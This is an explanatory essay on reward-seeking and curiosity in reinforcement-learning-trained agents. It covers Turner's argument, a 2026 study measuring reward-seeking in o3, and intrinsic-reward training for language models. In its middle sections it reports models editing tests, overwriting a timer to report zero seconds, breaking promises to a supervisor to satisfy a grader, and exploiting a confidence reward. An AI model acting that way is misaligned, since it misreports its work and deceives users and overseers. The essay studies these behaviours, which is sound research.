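The CoinRun agent could hardly have aimed at reward, since it had no information about how its training worked. A more capable agent might know that it is being trained and what produces its reward signals. Some researchers have worried that such an agent would seize control of those signals. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that controlling them is unlikely to be its main goal.

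Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which are mostly about recognising, picking up and dropping rubbish. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, it has no history of acting for the sake of button presses. It may even have a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would train it to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

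Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal in a maze is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for going to red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for fitness and produced animals that want food and company.

Turner thinks proofs that some algorithms find the best policy for a reward don't settle whether trained agents pursue reward either, because the proofs assume very thorough exploration. An agent that never tries the button need not come to seek the reward it gives, just as a person need not become addicted to a drug they have never taken, however rewarding it would be.

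Turner limits the argument to methods that learn a policy directly from reward, without planning. It wouldn't cover an agent that uses a world model to predict the reward from several plans and picks the plan with the highest predicted reward. A question posted in response, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

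Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more direct objection in a comment on Turner's essay. If an agent understands the world well, it will tend to get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour the first policy. Suppose human graders approve 90% of correct answers but 95% of answers written to impress them. An agent that aims for approval can then win it 5 percentage points more often than one that aims to be correct.

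Steve Byrnes, another commenter, thought the outcome could depend on what the agent learns first. If it already cares about the task and understands its situation, it might avoid experiences that would change its goals. He therefore claimed only that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

The disagreement is largely about whether two conditions hold. Reward and success at the task must differ often enough in training that an agent earns more reward by aiming at reward than by aiming at the task, and the agent must represent, at least roughly, what determines its reward. The CoinRun agent met neither condition. Language models are more likely to meet both, because their graders make mistakes and because they are trained on text about reward and grading before reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that the essay had not analysed this case.

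### Language models that follow the grader

Language models trained by reinforcement learning often score well without doing what the user wanted, for example by rewriting the tests that check their code. This doesn't by itself show that they aim at reward. A model may have learned to edit tests, just as the CoinRun agent learned to go right. Turner defended this distinction in a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. A reader replied with a harder case, in which a model told to make a function run quickly overwrote the timer to report zero seconds.

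*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that separates the two explanations. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, so changing that belief should change a reward-seeking model's behaviour.

The researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and in the other copy's documents these preferences are reversed. The researchers then give both copies ordinary programming tasks and compare how often they use each style. The documents never describe a model following either preference, so neither copy has an example to imitate. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be less reliable, because models sometimes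 recognise this as a test and choose the answer that makes them look good.

The contrast between grader and user is important because, in early trials with only one preference, models seemed to infer that if one authority liked a style, the others would too. To check the improved method, the researchers trained models to each please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, although it did less well with the model trained to please users.

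Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Over the run, the model's choices increasingly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Its choices among those three changed much less.

They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

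| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version mostly kept its promises when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and mostly broke them when it believed the grader didn't. This looks like extrinsic motivation by Ryan and Deci's definition, since the model was honest for the sake of a separate outcome.

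Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks where they learned to edit the tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of cheating can't easily explain the increase.

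Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from other developers' models. Anthropic reported in 2026 that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of this in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader, and suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is strong evidence that information about the grader influenced what the model did, at least during training.

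The results are a serious challenge to Turner's prediction, but they don't quite test it, because Turner's definition requires a model to give up the task for the reward. A model that writes code in the grader's favourite style still completes the task, and so does one that breaks a promise in order to finish it. One transcript comes closer. A user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, but the model saw that a grader was rewarding even ones and decided to satisfy the grader. The researchers picked this example for its clarity. Across their tests designed to elicit such behaviour, the two o3 versions acted to satisfy the grader in 39% to 42% of cases.

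The main trend also comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and a model may respond to graders in programming but not in conversation. The test does not show why a model wants a grader's approval. It might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to prevent further training from changing some other goal. To tell these apart, researchers would need to test whether the model still tries to please a grader when it believes the grade will have no consequences.

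## Language models trained on intrinsic rewards

Graders supplied the rewards for the models in those experiments. Researchers have also given language models novelty bonuses like those the Atari agents received, and have trained some models using only the model's own confidence as the reward. Whether any of these models is curious depends on what curiosity requires, and researchers disagree about that.

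### How reinforcement learning works on text

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how training a language model fits the usual reinforcement learning framework. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model itself. The next state is always the old text with the new token added. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the answer. It may come from a second model trained on people's preferences, or from an automatic check, such as running code against tests.

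A common training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same problem and compares them:

advantage = (reward for this answer − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

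This comparison treats all correct answers alike, which tends to narrow the range of methods the model tries. Suppose the model solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time and by drawing a diagram 10% of the time. Both methods earn the same advantage, but algebra appears six times as often, so training strengthens it about six times as much. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how models trained this way settle on a few patterns of reasoning.

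If a hard problem takes 20 steps to solve and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, only about 1% of its attempts succeed. Researchers therefore often report both pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is correct. A model whose answers have become too similar may do well on pass@1 but badly on pass@16.

### Bonuses for unusual answers

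In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried converting each chain of reasoning into a list of numbers, grouping similar lists into cells and counting the chains in each cell. Most chains landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts hardly distinguished them.

Their method, curiosity-driven exploration (CDE), instead uses two signals from the training system itself. The first rewards answers that the model finds improbable:

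surprise = −(average log probability of the answer's tokens)

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × surprise)

Here r is the reward for correctness, α scales the surprise, κ caps the bonus and ω is its weight. An answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, while one with probabilities of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11. With ω = 1, κ = 2, α = 0.5 and r = 1 for a correct answer, the unusual answer earns 1.35 if it is correct and the familiar one 1.05. If r = −1 for a wrong answer, they earn −0.65 and −0.95 when wrong. Training therefore favours unusual correct answers and penalises confident mistakes most.

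The second signal is disagreement among several value estimators, each trained on a different sample of the model's answers. Each estimator predicts the reward from a partly written answer, and the bonus depends on the standard deviation of their predictions. If four estimators predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.32. The disagreement shrank as training went on, much as a count-based bonus does.

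Dai and colleagues tested both signals on a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The surprise bonus raised its average on four mathematics tests from 48.2% with GRPO alone to 50.6%. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, pass@16 rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. The other signal, which used 16 value estimators, raised the average from 46.5% with PPO, another standard algorithm, to 48.6%. These gains are modest. The surprise bonus raised pass@1 on each year's AIME by 2.5 points, which is less than one extra problem out of 30. Its weight also had to decrease during training, because the average stayed at 48.2% when the researchers kept the weight constant.

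Yang and colleagues point out that a model can raise this kind of novelty score by writing incoherent text, which is also improbable. The cap in CDE keeps a wrong answer's total reward negative, however strange the text is. But the bonus still rewards improbable text whether it comes from a new idea or an odd choice of words.

Other methods differ mainly in what they count as novel. Yang and colleagues describe CD-RLHF, which applies a prediction-error bonus to individual tokens outside the model's most likely choices. i-MENTOR scores whole chains of reasoning using random network distillation, and MERCI does so using pseudo-counts. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) measures novelty using the model's internal representations of a batch of answers. If nine representations point in one direction and a tenth is at right angles to them, the tenth answer receives about nine times the bonus of each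 of the others. According to Yang and colleagues, nobody has compared the main methods of this kind on a shared benchmark.

Hu and colleagues avoid rewarding nonsense by giving the bonus only to correct answers:

novelty = 1 − similarity to the closest earlier answer, if correct; otherwise 0

A correct answer earns 0.1 if its similarity to the closest earlier answer is 0.9, and 0.6 if the similarity is 0.4. On six mathematics tests, this reward raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 from 47.1% to 51.1% and its pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%. The similarity scores come from text embeddings, a kind of representation that did not work when Dai and colleagues used it to count cells. One likely reason it worked here is that each answer is compared only with others to the same problem, using a graded distance instead of checking whether they share a cell.

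The bonus can't help on problems where every answer the model gives is wrong. For those problems, Hu and colleagues have the model continue from a promising partial solution, much as Go-Explore returns to places it has already reached. This method slightly lowered pass@16 when used alone, but combining it with the novelty bonus raised pass@16 to 73.2% and pass@1 to 52.0%.

### Confidence as the only reward

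Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, removed the correctness reward altogether. Their method, Intuitor, uses GRPO but scores each answer by the model's self-certainty, which measures how far its predictions for each next token are from an even spread over the vocabulary:

self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(even spread ‖ model's prediction)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, a 50–50 prediction has a divergence of 0 from the uniform distribution, and a 90–10 prediction has a divergence of 0.51. The model learns to write answers in which it is more certain of each next token.

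Zhao and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems without giving it the solutions, and compared it with a copy trained by GRPO on correct answers:

| Test | Before training | GRPO with solutions | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
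| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

Intuitor came close to GRPO on mathematics and did better on programming, which neither copy's reinforcement learning had covered. A smaller model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. Before training, it had mostly produced repetitive nonsense in response to chat-style prompts, so much of the gain came from learning to answer in a usable form rather than from learning mathematics. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *No Free Lunch* that, with three confidence rewards, early improvement came mainly from following instructions better, and that models already trained to follow instructions gained little.

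Confidence rewards are also easy to exploit. When Zhao and colleagues measured self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model, the model in training learned after about 100 updates to append an easy, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its self-certainty score while its accuracy collapsed. Measuring self-certainty with the current model prevented this exploit.

Language models trained on intrinsic rewards may not keep their early gains as training continues. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, most models improved for about 20 steps and then declined, some to below their starting level. The models also used words such as "but" and "wait" less often as training went on, which may mean that they reconsidered their reasoning less.

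He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the decline as sharpening, in which training amplifies whatever the model already prefers. They work this out for a related method that rewards answers agreeing with the majority of the model's own attempts. If a fraction p of the attempts give the majority answer, the best policy for the next round gives it with probability:

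p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. With β = 1, a majority of 60% becomes 80% and then 92%. Actual training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction, and the calculation is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 single problems, using a confidence reward. Training changed whether the model's most likely answer was correct on only three of them. On the other 22, it increased the model's confidence in its original answer. With larger training sets, accuracy rose early and later fell under five different rewards, and even the most stable settings collapsed at around 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led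 to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

That repetition is the textual equivalent of staring at a blank wall, which Schmidhuber's reward for improvement was meant to prevent. Confidence rewards favour answers to which the model assigns high probability, while CDE favours answers to which it assigns low probability. Researchers call both rewards intrinsic because both come from the model, but only CDE's is meant to encourage exploration. Confidence rewards can still help bring out what a model has already learned, and He and colleagues found them much safer on small training sets.

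### Five requirements for curiosity

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, argue that current language-model agents "do not explore curiously; they explore stochastically." A model's weights are fixed while it is in use, and they determine the probabilities it gives each possible next token after a given text. Sampling more randomly, generating many answers or searching a tree of possibilities changes which outputs the model produces, but doesn't improve its picture of the world.

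They reserve the word "curious" for systems that meet these requirements:

1. **Predict the environment.** The agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions. Predictions about its own text don't count.
2. **Update from interaction.** The predictions improve during an episode because of what the agent observes in it.
3. **Act to learn.** The agent chooses actions partly for how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
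4. **Retain the improvement.** What the agent learned stays available after the observations have left its context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can process at once.
5. **Choose what to investigate.** The agent decides for itself what is worth predicting.

An agent that meets the first four is curious about a subject somebody else has set. The fifth is needed only for open-ended curiosity.

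Suppose an agent has two equally likely hypotheses about a new material. One gives a 90% chance that the material will crack when heated, the other 10%, and both give a 50% chance that it will crack when cooled. An agent that picks tests at random may cool the material and learn nothing about which hypothesis is right. A curious agent heats it, because that test gives an expected 0.53 bits of information about this. It then updates the probability of each hypothesis and uses the new probabilities to choose the next test.

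### Applying the requirements

Amayuelas and colleagues say that CDE fails the first requirement, because its surprise bonus measures how improbable the model's answer is under the model itself. This is almost unavoidable for mathematics problems, because writing a token only adds it to the text, which leaves nothing about the environment to predict except the final reward.

The value estimators in CDE do predict that reward, which comes from a checker outside the model, so this half of the method comes closer to the first requirement than Amayuelas and colleagues' criticism suggests. But it doesn't make the finished model curious. The estimators improve between rounds of training, not while the model works on a problem, and the model runs without them once training ends.

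In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. Testing every proposal would have taken over a million GPU hours, so a second, frozen language model predicted each proposal's benefit from records of past experiments, and the proposing model learned from these predictions. The system periodically tested the proposals with the highest predicted benefit and added the results to the records. On new tasks, the trained model's proposals outperformed those of GPT-6-sol, a much stronger general model.

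This system meets the first requirement, since it predicts the results of real experiments. It largely meets the second. The predictor mostly kept its ability to rank proposals when new results were added to its records, while a predictor with fixed records eventually did worse than chance. The system also mostly meets the fourth, because the records outlast any one prompt, although the predictor has to read them again each time.

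The system fails the third requirement. Suppose the predictor assigns certainty to an improvement of 5 from one change, and predicts that another is equally likely to bring 12 or −6. The second experiment would provide more information, but its expected improvement is only 3, so the system runs the first. Lin and colleagues add a bonus for proposals of a less common type, but this rewards variety in the proposals, not expected learning. The system also fails the fifth requirement, because people chose the tasks and the measure of success.

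Other research agents come closer to meeting these requirements. AutoDiscovery prompts a language model for its degree of belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and uses the change to guide its search. Amayuelas and colleagues describe WorldLLM, which keeps hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language, revises them after each observation and seeks observations that its hypotheses predict badly. They present WorldLLM as meeting the first four requirements without any change to the model's weights, so they are criticizing how people usually build agents rather than language models as such.

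### Learning within the context window

The most serious objection is that language models already learn while in use. If a coding agent finds that a command fails without a certain option, the error message stays in its context, and the agent can use it to predict the next failure. In some settings, this in-context learning resembles gradually revising beliefs in light of evidence. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that it can satisfy the first two requirements, but they argue that it doesn't satisfy the third, because the agent doesn't choose actions for what they would teach it, or the fourth, because the improvement is lost once the text is no longer in the context.

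Their emphasis on fixed weights is less persuasive. A Q-learning program also runs a fixed rule, and learning changes the table of values that the rule reads. A language model's context could serve the same purpose as that table if the stored information improves the agent's predictions and guides its choices, as WorldLLM's written hypotheses do.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, tested whether in-context learning can supply a curiosity reward. They first trained a sequence model to predict observations in many simulated worlds, then froze it. As the model reads more of an agent's history in a new world, its predictions get better without any change to its weights. A separate policy then learned to collect data, with a reward for how much each observation helped:

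reward = sum over later observations of [log probability with this observation − log probability with it hidden]

If the model gives a later result a probability of 0.8 with the observation and 0.5 without it, that result adds 0.68 bits to the reward.

They wanted this reward to match the information gained about the world's hidden rules, but they proved that no reward built from a finite number of such predictions can do so in every environment. Seeing a kitchen, for instance, helps an agent predict that its next view will also be of a kitchen, even if it has learned nothing new about how the building works. When the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state, as in a series of separate experiments, the reward approaches the true information gain as the series gets longer.

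All three experiments were of this kind. In the first, the policy chose where to measure an unknown function, and some regions gave noisy readings. The second used the code-breaking game Mastermind, including a version in which one colour scrambled the feedback. In the third, a game, the policy combined stones and potions to discover rules of transformation. Without noise, a reward for plain surprise did well in both games. With noise, it led to worse results than choosing at random in all three experiments. The reward for helpful observations still worked with noise, and on the unknown function it did as well as training directly for accurate predictions.

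This is good evidence that in-context learning can support the third requirement. But the predictors were small models trained on the same family of worlds they were tested on. Elmoznino and colleagues note that large language models are often poorly calibrated, so their predictions might give a less reliable reward. The fourth requirement is also still unmet, because the learning ends with the context.

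Like the CoinRun agent, the trained policy no longer needs its reward, so it may just have learned good habits of exploration. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest testing the third requirement by offering an agent actions of similar value for its task and checking that it stops preferring the informative one when researchers remove the intrinsic signal. A policy that keeps exploring without the signal would fail this test, although it may still choose actions based on what they are likely to reveal.

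### Whether these agents are motivated to learn

Another reply is that agents with tools already investigate their surroundings when they run commands and read files. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three sets of tasks to test how agents respond to something unexpected. On command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. On tasks with everyday apps, in 98% of runs one model read that a command "returns the complete solution to this task", but it called the command in only 0.5%.

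An agent might leave such a file alone because using it looks like cheating, but that can't easily explain all the results. Allowing one model more reasoning raised its use of the solutions on command-line tasks from 11% to 37%, and the prompts that most increased use of the solutions also improved performance on the original tasks. Training on a narrow set of tasks made agents less likely to use what they found. The models tested were open models from 2025, and today's best may behave differently.

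Some developers now reward agents for what they learn about their environment instead of for producing varied text. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalises an agent when an observation adds nothing to what it has already seen. This discourages repetition, but avoiding repetition is much less demanding than choosing the most informative action.

On Barto's account, an agent is motivated to learn only if its choices depend on what it expects to learn. A model trained with CDE or Intuitor shows little sign of this, because the intrinsic reward shaped its answers during training but gives it nothing to investigate afterwards. An ordinary coding agent can meet the condition in a limited way when it opens a file because it expects to find the cause of a bug there. But it seeks that information to fix the bug, which is extrinsic motivation in Ryan and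 Deci's terms.

The case for calling WorldLLM intrinsically motivated is stronger, at least on Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, because it has no task reward and chooses what to do by comparing its predictions with what it observes. It doesn't need to meet all five requirements to count as intrinsically motivated. A person with severe amnesia can be curious about a stranger even if they forget what they learn within minutes, so the fourth requirement concerns whether curiosity leads to lasting knowledge, not whether the person is curious. A student can also be curious about a subject that a teacher chose.

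For most language-model agents the evidence is weaker, because their predictions and reasons for acting are hidden inside a large network. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in these agents, but that this doesn't show it is absent. Current agents can therefore be motivated to learn in order to finish a task, and a few specially built ones are motivated, in Barto's sense, to learn without a task. None of these experiments tests whether an agent finds learning interesting or enjoyable, which Ryan and Deci's definition of intrinsic motivation also requires.
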